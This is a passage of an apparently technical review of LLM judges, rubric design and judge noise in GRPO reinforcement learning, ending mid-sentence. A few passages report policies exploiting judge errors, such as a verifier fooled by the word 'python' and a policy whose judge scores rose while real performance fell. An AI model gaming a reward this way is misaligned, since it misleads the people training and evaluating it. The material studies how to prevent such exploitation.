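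The travel study by Zheng and colleagues separates the effect of repeating a call from the effect of rearranging an answer. It adapted five real queries for two, three, five and eight travellers, and used a good, a medium and a poor plan for each case, for a total of 60 plans. Each plan had 55 reworked versions, five for each of 11 kinds of change.

A program made some of the changes, such as reordering the sections about each traveller or turning prose into bullet points. A language model made the others, working from a structured record of the plan's facts so that it would not add or drop any. The table gives the three judges' variances at temperature zero for medium and good plans with eight travellers.

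| Judge | Plan | Exact repeats | Reworked versions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Plus | medium | 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| | good | 0.19 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | medium | 0.00 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| | good | 0.00 | 1.46 | 1.46 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | medium | 1.31 | 1.32 | 0.01 |
| | good | 0.49 | 1.22 | 0.73 |

The last column, which is not in the study, subtracts the judge noise to give a rough estimate of how much variance presentation adds. Zheng and colleagues use the figures without this subtraction, which can mislead. For DeepSeek's scores on medium plans, judge noise could account for nearly all of the sizable variance that seems to come from presentation.

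Gemini gave the same score each time it judged the same text, so a test that only repeated calls would have found no noise. But it was also the most sensitive to presentation. In one case, its score for a plan for three travellers rose from 3.5 to 5.5 when only the order in which the plan discussed them changed. A program did the reordering, so a careless rewrite can't explain the difference.

Rewrites that changed how prominent each traveller's needs were tended to affect scores the most. Averaged over the three judges, the score variance for eight travellers was 0.93 when the rewrite reversed the order of cause and effect in explanations of trade-offs, and 0.90 when it moved the evidence about poorly served travellers. The variance was 0.52 when only spacing, bullet style and emphasis changed, and 0.34 for exact repeats. Scores for poor plans varied less than scores for medium or good ones,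 probably because they were already near the bottom of the scale.

The order of the answers doesn't always change the verdict. In a pilot test, Ayyagari swapped the positions of two models' answers, and the same model won overall in every run. One of the models was clearly stronger, though, so the test doesn't rule out an effect on close comparisons.

### Rounding an uncertain judgment

Before writing a score, a judge assigns a probability to each possible score, but the reward usually uses only one score. The table shows invented probabilities for two answers.

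| | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Likeliest score | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 7 | 7.1 |
| Answer B | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 | 7 | 6.2 |

At temperature zero both answers get a 7, although the probabilities favour A by almost a point. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, argue that this discards information the judge has. They prove that two different sets of probabilities can share a likeliest score and have different expected scores, as in the table. The expected score is

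$$S = \sum_s s \, p(s)$$

where $p(s)$ is the probability of score $s$. This also loses some information, since a certain 7 has the same expected score as an even split between 6 and 8.

Rounding can also magnify small disturbances. Suppose the probabilities for B were 0.40 for a 5, 0.19 for a 6 and 0.41 for a 7. A slight numerical change or a different adjective in the answer could make 5 the most likely score. At temperature zero, the reward would then drop from 7 to 5, even though the expected score would barely change.

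Wang and colleagues asked the judge for a score out of 100, calculated the expected score and converted it back to the original scale. They then measured how often each judge's separate scores for two answers conflicted with its verdict when it saw them side by side. For Llama 3.1 70B, the conflict rate fell from 23.3% of pairs with ordinary five-point scores to 14.9% with the converted scores. For GPT-4o, it fell from 28.0% to 22.6%. Part of the improvement may come from having fewer ties, because a tied score counts as a conflict whenever the side-by-side comparison has a winner.

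They also used the scores to choose preferred and rejected answers for direct preference optimization, which trains a model on such pairs. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which GPT-4o compares answers, Llama 3.1 8B had a length-adjusted win rate of 20.5% when trained with the new scores and 19.1% when trained with five-point scores. For Qwen2.5 7B, the rates were 18.5% and 16.8%. These gains are small and come from a different kind of training than GRPO, but they suggest that the discarded information can be useful.

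Using the expected score removes the randomness of sampling the final number. If the judge writes an explanation first, the probabilities still depend on what it happened to write. The method also needs access to the token probabilities, which some commercial interfaces don't provide. Signs of a rounding problem include many tied answers, scores that cluster on a few values, and repeated scores that jump between two values while the probabilities barely change.

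### Unstated trade-offs

Suppose a judge rates the bicarbonate answer that calculated 780 mEq correctly but recommended a dangerous dose 10 for arithmetic and 2 for safety. With equal weights, the overall score is 6. If the judge gives safety 70% of the weight on the next call, the score falls to 4.4, even though neither rating has changed. If both ratings were 6, the weights would not affect the score.

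Zheng and colleagues describe the same effect for a plan that serves several travellers, with $u_i$ for how well it serves traveller $i$. If the judge's weights vary by chance around the intended ones, and by similar amounts for each traveller, they add a variance of

$$\frac{n^2}{n-1}\,\sigma_\eta^2\,\operatorname{Var}_i(u_i)$$

to the score. Here $n$ is the number of travellers, $\sigma_\eta^2$ is the variance of each weight, and $\operatorname{Var}_i(u_i)$ measures how unequally the plan serves them. The added variance is zero if the weights stay fixed or the plan serves everyone equally well.

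A holistic judge doesn't report its weights, so Zheng and colleagues had Gemini-3-Flash write down a weight and a satisfaction score for each traveller. They then compared the weights across reworked versions of the same plan. In one version of a plan for five people, the model shifted weight from three travellers the plan served well to two it served badly, which lowered the overall score by 0.69 points.

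Such large shifts were unusual. Changes in the weights explained only 2% to 7% of the variance across versions, and most of the rest came from changes in the satisfaction scores. With eight travellers, the average shift due to weights was 14% of the scores' standard deviation. Zheng and colleagues present this as the share of GRPO's signal that the shifts could corrupt. But they use the standard deviation across versions of the same plan, so the 14% doesn't measure how large the shifts are relative to real differences between answers.

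The experiment may also understate the problem, because a judge that has to write down its weights might apply them more consistently than one that doesn't. It is unknown how much of an ordinary holistic judge's noise comes from changing trade-offs. Evidence for this cause would include less repeatable scores for answers with mixed strengths than for uniformly good or bad ones, and explanations that emphasise different qualities from call to call.

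### What a rubric can remove

A rubric can keep the judge from deciding how much each quality counts. The rubric lists the qualities, the judge gives a verdict on each, and a program combines the verdicts with fixed weights. If the judge reads the rubric but still returns one overall rating, it can still weigh the qualities differently each time.

A rubric can make a judge's verdicts less sensitive to random sampling and unrepeatable server arithmetic, though it can't remove either. If a judge returns "yes" on a criterion with probability $p$, the variance of that verdict is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5 and about 0.05 when $p$ is 0.95. A criterion such as "recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours" should usually push $p$ close to 0 or 1. "Explains the risk adequately" may leave $p$ near 0.5, and the verdict will then keep changing between runs however precisely the rubric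 fixes the weights.

Presentation and rounding fall between these cases. A precise criterion may direct the judge to the same fact wherever it appears in the answer, but the judge still has to find it, and different wording may affect the verdict. A yes-or-no verdict rounds more coarsely than a ten-point scale. In the bicarbonate rubric, changing the verdict on a criterion worth 4 of the 22 points moves the reward by 0.18, so one vague criterion with a large weight can make the reward noisy.

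## What judge noise does to a policy update

Noise in a judge's scores can give an answer an advantage of the wrong sign, so the update makes a good answer less likely or a bad one more likely. This happens more often when the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is lower.

### The chance of getting the sign right

Let $R_i$ be the score that answer $i$ would average over many judge calls, and $\xi_i$ the error in the single call that training uses. Subtracting the group's mean from the answer's score leaves

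$$\hat\Delta_i = (R_i - \bar R) + (\xi_i - \bar\xi)$$

The first bracket is the gap that training should use, and the second is noise. If the errors are independent and each has variance $\sigma^2$, the noise in the gap has variance

$$\left(1-\tfrac1G\right)^2\sigma^2 + \frac{G-1}{G^2}\,\sigma^2 = \sigma^2\left(1-\tfrac1G\right)$$

This is slightly less than $\sigma^2$ because the mean of $G$ answers includes part of the answer's own error, which the subtraction removes. Dividing by the group's standard deviation doesn't affect the sign, so the sign is wrong only when the noise pushes the gap past zero. For normally distributed errors and an answer whose true gap is one standard deviation of the between-answer spread, Zheng and colleagues derive

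$$p_{\text{correct}} = \Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{G}{G-1}\cdot\text{SNR}}\,\right)$$

Here $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. The table applies the formula to groups of eight and adds two cases not in their paper.

| SNR | One standard deviation from the mean | Half a standard deviation | Average over all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 70% | 61% | 65% |
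| 1 | 86% | 70% | 75% |
| 4 | 98% | 86% | 85% |

The last column assumes that the answers' true scores also follow a normal distribution, which gives a probability of $\tfrac12 + \arctan(\sqrt{\text{SNR}})/\pi$. This probability is lower than the one in the first column because most answers lie less than one standard deviation from the mean. Each of the extra sign errors does relatively little harm, since an answer close to the mean should have little effect on the update anyway.

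The formula assumes that the errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and the same variance for every answer. Zheng and colleagues call its results optimistic, partly because errors on answers to the same prompt may be correlated. Subtracting the mean removes an error that all eight answers share, so correlated errors are harmful when they affect only some of the answers, such as those that use bullet points.

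"Correct" here means the sign that the judge's own average score would give, so the formula doesn't count bias as an error.

### Noise slows learning and bias redirects it

Zero-mean noise does not change the average score for any kind of answer. Over many groups the errors tend to cancel, while the real differences between answers keep pushing the policy in the same direction.

A rough calculation shows how many more answers training needs to average out the judge's errors. GRPO divides by the observed standard deviation, which includes the noise, so the expected advantage shrinks to about $\sqrt{\text{SNR}/(1+\text{SNR})}$ of its noise-free size. That is 89% at an SNR of 4, 71% at 1 and 45% at 0.25. The random part of an average over $n$ answers shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, so training needs about $(1+\text{SNR})/\text{SNR}$ times as many answers to estimate the update as precisely as it would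 with a noise-free judge. This means 1.25 times as many at an SNR of 4, twice as many at 1 and five times as many at 0.25.

Bias doesn't cancel in this way. A judge's preference for long answers affects every group, and more training data only makes it easier for the policy to learn that preference. Within one group, noise and bias can look identical, since a weak answer might score high by luck or because it has a feature the judge always rewards. The error is bias if it recurs when the policy writes similar answers to other prompts.

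### Full-sized updates from equally good answers

The calculation above assumes that the answers differ in quality. When they don't, dividing by the standard deviation turns noise into a full-sized update.

Suppose eight answers are equally good, and the judge's scores for them differ by only a few hundredths of a point. The invented scores below have a mean of 6.00 and a standard deviation of 0.02.

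| Answer | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 6.01 | 5.98 | 6.03 | 6.00 | 6.01 | 5.96 | 6.01 | 6.00 |
| Advantage | 0.5 | −1 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | −2 | 0.5 | 0 |

These advantages are the same as those in the first worked group, where the scores ranged from 2 to 9. GRPO would reinforce C and discourage F just as strongly here, although these score differences are pure chance. Implementations usually add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, but a constant of 0.0001 would shrink these advantages by only 0.5%.

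One remedy is Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that subtracts the group's mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The advantages above would then range from −0.04 to 0.03, a hundredth of the size of the first group's under the same method.

Leaving out the division by the group's standard deviation works best when judge noise is small compared with the real differences between answers in other groups. Suppose the noise has a variance of 1 and the true scores in an informative group have a variance of 4. The observed standard deviation is then √5, or about 2.2, in that group and about 1 in a group of equally good answers. Without the division, the group of equally good answers still produces advantages about 45% as large as those in the informative group. If the judge is much noisier on some prompts than others, the noisiest groups may produce the largest updates.

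Another remedy is to skip groups that contain little signal. DAPO, also a variant of GRPO, discards groups whose answers all receive the same reward. That rarely happens when a judge gives finely graded scores, because noise gives even equally good answers different scores. The cut-off for discarding a group therefore has to depend on the measured noise.

Skipping groups whose observed variance is below the judge's noise variance is a natural but weak filter. If noise and quality are both normally distributed, 43% of groups of eight equally good answers would still pass by chance. Doubling the cut-off would remove 95% of all groups of equally good answers, but also 57% of groups with an SNR of 1 and about a tenth of those with an SNR of 4. A strict cut-off therefore makes sense only when answers take little compute to generate or many groups contain no real differences.

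### Judges that score every answer alike

A judge can also fail by giving nearly the same score to every answer the policy is likely to write. Razin and colleagues prove that such a reward, even if it ranks every pair of answers correctly, can train a policy arbitrarily more slowly than one that ranks almost every pair wrongly. The proof uses a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for each possible answer. In their experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters, a less accurate reward sometimes trained a better policy than the true reward because its scores varied more.

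They also prove that the best reward depends on the policy. A criterion such as "applies the bicarbonate formula" might distinguish well between a weak model's answers but give all of a strong model's answers the same mark.

Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, describe a judge whose scores barely varied. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to write the reasoning for a coding problem. A second, fixed model turned that reasoning into a program, and automated tests checked the program. Half of the reward came from the tests, and the other half was a rubric-based quality score multiplied by how much the reasoning improved the second model's success rate.

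A prompted Qwen2.5-7B judge, used to supply the quality score, gave full marks to 573 of 600 logged samples. The table shows the share of benchmark problems solved on the first attempt.

| Reward | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| No training | 50.5% |
| Tests only | 52.3% |
| Tests, with the prompted judge's quality scores | 51.5% |
| Tests, with a trained reward model's quality scores | 54.9% |

The prompted judge and the trained reward model used the same rubric dimensions, so a rubric alone didn't ensure that scores varied. The policy could still learn with the prompted judge because test results and measured improvement differed between answers. If the judge's score had been the whole reward and full marks had fallen at random, all eight answers would have tied in about 69% of groups. Han and colleagues attribute the prompted judge's weaker result to this lack of variation, which is plausible.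 But the reward model had also learned from pairs of sound and deliberately flawed reasoning, so its scores may have been more accurate as well as more varied. The 0.7-point gap between the prompted judge and tests alone could be due to chance.

Sometimes the judge is accurate and the answers are equally good. Kim, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Tutor*, try to separate such answers by making the prompts harder. At the start of each pass through the data, a larger model compares two of the policy's answers to each prompt. If it finds no difference in quality, it adds a requirement to the prompt and matching criteria to the rubric.

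A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen policy trained this way averaged 52.0 across five instruction-following measures, up from 49.1 before training. Training on the original prompts and rubrics gave 50.5, and adding rubric criteria that targeted the policy's weaknesses, without changing the prompts, gave 51.0. The gains are small, and the reported standard errors of 0.1 to 0.3 points measure variation across repeated evaluations, not across training runs. The ordering still fits the idea that a better rubric can't distinguish between answers that don't differ.

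### Experiments with added noise

To measure how much noise training tolerates, researchers start with a reliable reward, such as a maths answer key, and corrupt it by known amounts. For a right-or-wrong reward, let $a$ be the share of wrong answers the corrupted reward accepts and $b$ the share of right answers it rejects. The expected reward is then $1-b$ for a right answer and $a$ for a wrong one. The difference between them, which is 1 without noise, falls to

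$$c = 1 - a - b$$

If $c$ is positive, right answers still get a higher reward on average than wrong ones. If $c$ is zero, the reward carries no information about which answers are right, and if $c$ is negative, training favours wrong answers.

*Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) shows that random flips shrink the expected Dr. GRPO update by the same factor $c$. Standard GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Flips inflate that standard deviation most when it would otherwise be small, so the update shrinks further on prompts that the policy nearly always gets wrong or nearly always gets right. With $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.2$, the update shrinks to about 70% of its clean size if the policy is right half the time, about 45% if it is right 5% of the time, and about 36% if it is right 95% of the time.

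They trained small models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and flipped each answer's reward independently. The table shows accuracy after Dr. GRPO training. The SNR column, which is not from their paper, applies to a prompt the policy answers correctly half the time.

| Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | SNR | Qwen3-0.6B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | no noise | 74.3% | 65.7% |
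| 5% | 15% | 1.8 | 71.1% | 60.1% |
| 10% | 20% | 1.0 | 69.4% | 59.8% |
| 20% | 30% | 0.34 | 65.9% | 53.0% |
| 30% | 40% | 0.10 | 62.2% | 50.2% |
| 40% | 50% | 0.01 | 48.4% | 35.0% |

An SNR of 1 lowered these models' scores by five or six points. The drop varied far more on MATH, a harder set of problems. With the 30% and 40% error rates, Qwen3-4B fell from 52.2% to 24.9% while Llama-3.2-3B lost only 0.2 points, so no single SNR threshold would have predicted both results.

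Noise slowed learning here and also lowered final accuracy. One reason is that noise weakens the reward's effect on the policy but not the effect of the penalty for moving away from the starting policy, so training settles on a policy that has improved less. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that, in their model of GRPO, longer training can't recover the lost improvement.

Their correction estimates the two error rates and adjusts the rewards to cancel the shrinkage. At the 10% and 20% error rates, it raised Qwen3-0.6B from 69.4% to 71.2% and Llama-3.2-1B from 59.8% to 71.0%. Llama's corrected score is higher than the 65.7% it reached without noise. They suggest the correction may act as regularization and help the model generalize.

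A simpler possible explanation for the gain is that the correction weakens the penalty relative to the advantages. Because the correction uses the same error rates for every prompt, in Dr. GRPO it only multiplies every advantage by $1/c$, which leaves the signal-to-noise ratio unchanged. A noise-free run with a weaker penalty would show whether this accounts for the gain.

The correction also helped with real reward models, whose scores were converted to right or wrong. The largest improvement, from 52.5% to 59.2%, came with a reward model that rejected 39% of correct answers in a calibration set.

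*Rate or Fate?* (2026) removes the penalty and trains Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems, with five runs for each noise level. It flips the verifier's verdict on each program independently. Gupta and Joshi's (2026) survey of 58 studies, *Checking the Checkers*, reports that the policy learned when $c$ was positive, stalled when it was zero and collapsed when it was negative. With $c = 0.3$, the policy solved 16.0% of validation problems when most errors were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives, compared with 20.8% without noise. The theory in *Rate or Fate?* predicts that, without a penalty, a positive $c$ affects only the speed of learning, but slower learning can still produce a worse final policy when the training budget is fixed.

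### One flipped answer or a whole flipped group

How much damage a given error rate does can depend on which answers the errors affect together. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems and scored it on 90 others. They reversed the test results for all the answers in a group at once in one condition, and for individual answers or individual tests in others.

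| Noise at a 10% rate | Training runs | Best validation score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0.900 |
| Whole group reversed | 6 | 0.891 |
| Individual answers reversed | 2 | 0.864 |
| Individual test results reversed | 2 | 0.854 |

Reversing the whole group was the mildest kind of noise. Late in training, the average score was within one percentage point of the clean runs at noise rates up to 20%, and about two points below them at 30%. The confidence intervals include larger losses, and at a 20% rate the interval ran from a 2.9-point loss to a 1.8-point gain.

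Group normalisation helps explain the difference. Reversing a whole group's rewards changes the sign of every advantage, so if this happens with probability $p$, the average update is $1-2p$ times the clean one. If all eight programs pass, reversing the group marks all eight as failing, which is still a tie and produces no update. If each reward instead flips independently with a probability of 10%, at least one of the eight flips 57% of the time. If exactly one flips, that correct program gets an advantage of −2.65. These false contrasts should become more common as the policy improves and more groups consist entirely of correct answers.

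A judge that grades each answer in a separate call makes errors more like the individual reversals, so the mild losses from reversing whole groups are the wrong basis for estimating the harm from judge noise.

### Errors that depend on the answer

Most of the evidence that training tolerates noise comes from maths and code, and some of it has little bearing on noise. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which completely random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500, a maths benchmark, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. Researchers disagree about why, and one explanation is that the Qwen model had already seen the test problems. If a policy improves without any useful reward, its improvement under a noisy reward doesn't show that training overcame the noise. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained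 a policy, 44 used a Qwen model.

The larger difficulty is that a judge's errors depend on an answer's content and wording. In an experiment by Egashira and colleagues, which Gupta and Joshi summarise, a verifier for arithmetic problems accepted wrong answers that contained the word "python". The policy's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for clean training. When the word worked only half the time, the policy didn't learn to use it.

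That last result suggests that removing a judge's random errors without removing its bias could make the reward easier to exploit, because the errors may make the bias harder for the policy to discover. The evidence is one controlled experiment with an artificial trigger, but it is a reason to check for bias again after making a judge more repeatable.

Tolerance for random errors therefore applies to only part of a judge's error. Variation between repeated calls resembles the independent flips in these experiments, so it should mostly slow learning. Presentation variance may look like noise while the policy varies its wording and layout by chance, but if a particular order or format reliably scores higher, the policy can learn to use it, and the variance then acts as bias.

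Plesner and colleagues also tested real judges, which read each program and predicted whether it would pass each test. A policy trained with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen judge reached 0.871 on the actual tests, close to the 0.900 from clean training. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the policy peaked at 0.704 early in training and then fell to 0.652 while the judge's scores kept rising. Both judges accepted more than 90% of correct results, but the smaller one's pass predictions were less often right. One run per judge is too few to establish which property caused the decline. Still, one would expect judge scores to rise while real performance falls if the policy can learn to trigger the judge's errors, but not if those errors are random flips.

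Measurements of a judge's errors made before training can also go out of date. Gupta and Joshi cite a study outside reinforcement learning in which a model checking answers without a reference correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak generator but only 17% from a strong one. A policy that improves during training may cause a similar shift, so it is better to measure the judge's errors on the policy's current answers.

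## Deciding what the rubric should say

Whoever writes a rubric has to choose how specific to make it. The table gives four versions of the standard for the bicarbonate question. The criteria for the single prompt come from Gunjal and colleagues' published rubric, and the wording in the other rows is invented.

| Level | What the judge reads | What the judge has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Generic quality scale | "Rate the answer from 1 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and clarity." | The safe dose, the main danger, and how much each quality counts |
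| Rubric for a skill or domain | "The dose suits the patient's weight and blood values." "The answer warns about the main danger of the treatment." | The safe dose and the main danger |
| Rubric for the single prompt | "Recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours." "Explains why only a partial correction comes first." | Whether the answer contains these points |
| Rubric with a reference answer | The same criteria, plus a doctor's own answer | Whether any difference from the doctor's answer matters |

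When a rubric is written for a single prompt, its author works out the safe dose once and the judge only has to look for it in the response. With the generic scale, the judge has to work out the dose on every call and may reach a different answer each time. The more specific rubric should therefore make scores more repeatable, especially when the judge is unsure of the facts. But the judge will also repeat the author's mistakes. If the rubric wrongly specified 500 mEq, the judge would penalise the safe dose on every call.

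Rubrics written for a single prompt also take more work. A training set of 10,000 prompts needs 10,000 rubrics, so a language model usually writes them. But a shared rubric for dosing questions could cover hundreds of prompts, and an expert could check it line by line.

### Reusable rubrics for a skill or domain

FLASK (2023), an early grading scheme, replaced the single overall grade with separate scores for skills such as factuality and completeness. It also compared a model's scores with human scores.

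Two methods from June 2026 produce reusable grading instructions. *Beyond Rubrics* (Yue, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents Eval-Skill, which produces one guide per domain. Each guide contains a workflow for comparing answers and a list of principles for particular situations. A strong model drafts several workflows from 100 comparisons whose best answer is known. The method keeps the workflows that lead the judge to the most correct choices, then adds principles to them. The table shows how often judges picked the best answer on the benchmark RewardBench 2.

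| Judge | No guidance | Judge's own rubric for each prompt | Eval-Skill guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.0% | 50.6% | 70.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.3% | 68.7% | 86.8% |

The domain guides drew on 100 labelled comparisons, while the models wrote the prompt rubrics from the prompt alone, so these results don't show that general guidance beats specific guidance.

A guide can also reduce accuracy outside its domain. The guide for factual questions raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on them from 52.2% to 64.3%, but a guide for judging whether answers stay on topic lowered its accuracy on those same factual questions by about a fifth. On pairs of answers to medical questions, only DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy improved significantly. Yue and colleagues attribute this partly to the medical knowledge the task requires, which the judge must supply when the guide is general.

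*Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the judge a written procedure and a library of rubrics, checklists and checking tools to open as needed. With Qwen3.5-27B as judge, this raised average accuracy over three benchmarks from 83.9% to 86.2%. Pasting the resources into the prompt instead lowered accuracy from 83.9% to 81.0%, so more criteria alone did not help. When the library also held material for the individual example, such as a reference answer or specific constraints, accuracy reached 89.1%.

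The results for both methods concern accuracy and don't show whether the guides reduce judge noise. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) measured repeatability for reusable rubrics from six methods by rerunning the same judge and counting how often its preferred answer changed. The rate ranged from 13.9% to 37.8%, depending on the rubric.

The Auto-Rubric method produced the steadiest rubric, but different judges agreed least when using it, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.32. On one dataset, only 3% of its criteria applied to a typical prompt, so it may have been steady partly because the judge had little to decide. The comparison included only reusable rubrics, so it doesn't show whether a rubric written for a single prompt would be steadier.

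### An exam with and without its answer key

In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) tested what a rubric contributes by removing parts of it while keeping the questions, answers and judges the same.

The experiment used 24 questions from Taiwanese national exams in eight subjects. They included short-answer, essay and drawing questions, and the models described their drawings in words. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 each ran at three levels of reasoning effort, and all six configurations both wrote answers and graded them. To anchor the scale, the judges also graded an empty answer sheet and one with the official answers. Each judge graded every sheet three times, for a total of 3,456 grades.

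The anchors scored as expected, with the empty sheet getting zero every time and the official answers averaging 99% of full marks on the 16 questions that had them. Repeated grades from the same judge were identical in 73% of cases. More reasoning made judges more consistent but barely changed the average grade. The standard deviation of Luna's repeated grades was 0.080 of full marks at low effort and 0.038 at high effort.

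Lin then took 12 questions with detailed rubrics and had the six judges grade all the answers again under two conditions. In one, the judges saw the official answer but not the criteria or scoring levels. In the other, they didn't see the official answer either.

| What the judges saw | Intraclass correlation | Spread between writers, compared with the full rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Full rubric | 0.880 | 100% |
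| Official answer only | 0.888 | 114% |
| Question and answer only | 0.628 | 68% |

The last column gives the median for the five questions on which the writers' scores clearly differed. When the judges had the official answer, the criteria made no measurable difference to reliability. Without either the official answer or the criteria, scores also rose by 7.4% of full marks.

The effect of removing the official answer depended on whether the judges could work it out themselves. The spread stayed above 100% on a maths question and a civics question they could solve, but fell to between 30% and 36% on questions they could check only against the official answer. This supports the idea that a specific rubric helps most by supplying facts the judge lacks.

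The three reliability figures combine each judge's own noise with disagreement between judges, because each judge graded only once per condition. The figures also pool answers to different questions, which inflates them.

Six other questions in the main experiment had no published rubric and at most an official answer. Their intraclass correlation was 0.466, about half that of the other questions, but the judges disagreed no more than usual. The gap between the highest and lowest judges' scores averaged 0.080 of full marks, compared with 0.085 and 0.092 for the two groups with detailed rubrics. But the answers' average scores varied much less, with a standard deviation of 0.043, compared with at least 0.22 elsewhere.

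Each judge's repeated grades also varied less on these six questions than on any other group, with a standard deviation of 0.019. A designer who looked only at judge noise would have preferred grading without a rubric. But most of the six questions asked for free-form writing, so the kind of question, rather than the missing rubric, may explain the low variation.

### From exams to open-ended tasks

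Many exam questions have an official answer and a fixed number of points. The bicarbonate question is similar, since a doctor can state a safe starting dose and a reason for it. A request for a persuasive letter has no single correct answer. Someone could write a good letter for the judge to use as a reference, but another good letter might share none of its arguments, and a judge that compared them too literally would penalise the second letter.

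The essays in Lin's experiment are closer to this case, and the rubrics didn't measurably help. The six writers' essays scored within 0.04 of one another whether the judges had a rubric with up to 26 levels or no guidance. Perhaps the essays were equally good, or the judges couldn't tell them apart. Deciding between these explanations would require human graders, which the experiment didn't have.

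The experiment also lacks a condition with detailed criteria but no official answer, the one that matters most for open-ended tasks. Three of the 12 questions had no official answer, but all three were essays that the judges never separated. For the other nine, criteria added little to an answer key, but the experiment doesn't show how well they could replace one. A criterion such as "recommends about 150 mEq" contains the key fact from a reference answer, so it may provide much of the same benefit.

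### What the criteria demand

In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) separately varied a rubric's content, its layout and the judge. In their main task, the judge graded security reports on 12 made-up cloud computing systems. The researchers had planted the security problems themselves, so they knew which reports were correct. One rubric had six hand-written checks per system, and the other had 12 checks written by Claude Opus 5.5. A report passed the checklist only if the judge answered "yes" to every check.

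| Layout | Correct reports passed, hand-written checks | Correct reports passed, model-written checks |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no checklist | 95.8% | 4.2% |
| One paragraph, read as a whole | 97.9% | 4.2% |
| Each check rated from 1 to 5 | 95.8% | 8.3% |

Both rubrics caught every flawed report in all three layouts. Switching judges changed the checklist results by only a few points. The model-written checks failed correct reports for omitting things the task didn't require, such as a recommendation to disable anonymous access.

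The rubric was almost useless for recognising a correct report. A repeatability test would not have exposed this, because rerunning a rubric unchanged altered at most 3.2% of the verdicts on individual checks.

Requiring every check to pass made the damage worse. If each of ten checks wrongly fails 5% of correct reports, and these errors are independent, only $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%, of correct reports pass. With a weighted sum, a report that misses an unrequested requirement loses only that item's points. In GRPO, the requirement has no effect if every answer in the group misses it. If some answers include the unrequested advice, the update rewards those answers, and the policy learns to add the advice everywhere.

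Layout did matter on RAGTruth, a dataset in which people marked whether answers were faithful to their source documents. Without a rubric, the judge passed 80.6% of the faithful answers. With a list of ten generic checks for faithfulness, it passed 41.2%, but with the same checks written as one paragraph, it passed 75.0%. Some checks forbade any conclusion beyond the sources, although combining several passages usually takes a little inference. One such inference was enough to fail an answer when the checks were a list, but the judge could overlook it when they were a paragraph.

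### Splitting an overall grade

Dividing a grade into criteria doesn't guarantee better agreement with people. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) compared overall grades with separate criteria on two tasks. In one, people and models judged whether answers followed instructions, either by rating each answer from 1 to 5 or by answering yes/no questions written for each instruction. The table gives Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that is 1 when two sets of scores put everything in the same order.

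| Judge's grading method | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| One overall rating | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Yes/no questions, one call each | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Yes/no questions, all in one call | 0.17 | 0.17 |

When the judge answered all the questions in one call, it was heavily biased towards "yes". Asking each question in a separate call avoided most of this bias but cost more.

The other task was grading school essays, and the results were mixed. On one essay topic, GPT-4o agreed with people more on some criteria than on the overall grade, and less on others. On the other two topics, when it graded each criterion in its own call, agreement was lower on every criterion than on the overall grade. When it graded all the criteria in one call, agreement was slightly higher on content than on the overall grade, but lower on the other criteria. Adding context and three graded example essays helped.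 On the first topic, agreement on word choice rose from 0.45 to 0.55.

Huynh and colleagues compared the judge's overall grades with people's overall grades, and its separate verdicts with people's separate verdicts. A lower correlation for the separate verdicts could mean that the narrower questions are harder to agree on, even if the combined verdicts would rank answers well. The experiment measured the judge's agreement with people, not its repeatability, so splitting might still have reduced judge noise.

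### Rubrics written by language models

The simplest way to get a rubric for each prompt is to show a model the prompt and ask for criteria. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found that this can be worse than using no rubric. They tested it on JudgeBench, where a judge picks the better of two answers to hard questions on knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding. Each model wrote the criteria and then judged with them.

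| Source of the criteria | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 55.6% | 57.4% |
| Prompt alone | 42.9% | 41.5% |
| Prompt and sample answers | 66.8% | 56.0% |
| Recursive decomposition, equal weights | 70.0% | 61.1% |
| Recursive decomposition, weights adjusted for overlap | 73.3% | 64.8% |

A model that sees only the prompt has to guess where answers will differ. Sample answers show it. They raised both judges' accuracy by more than 14 points compared with the prompt alone, though Llama still scored slightly below its result with no rubric. Shen and colleagues' own method, recursive decomposition, goes further:

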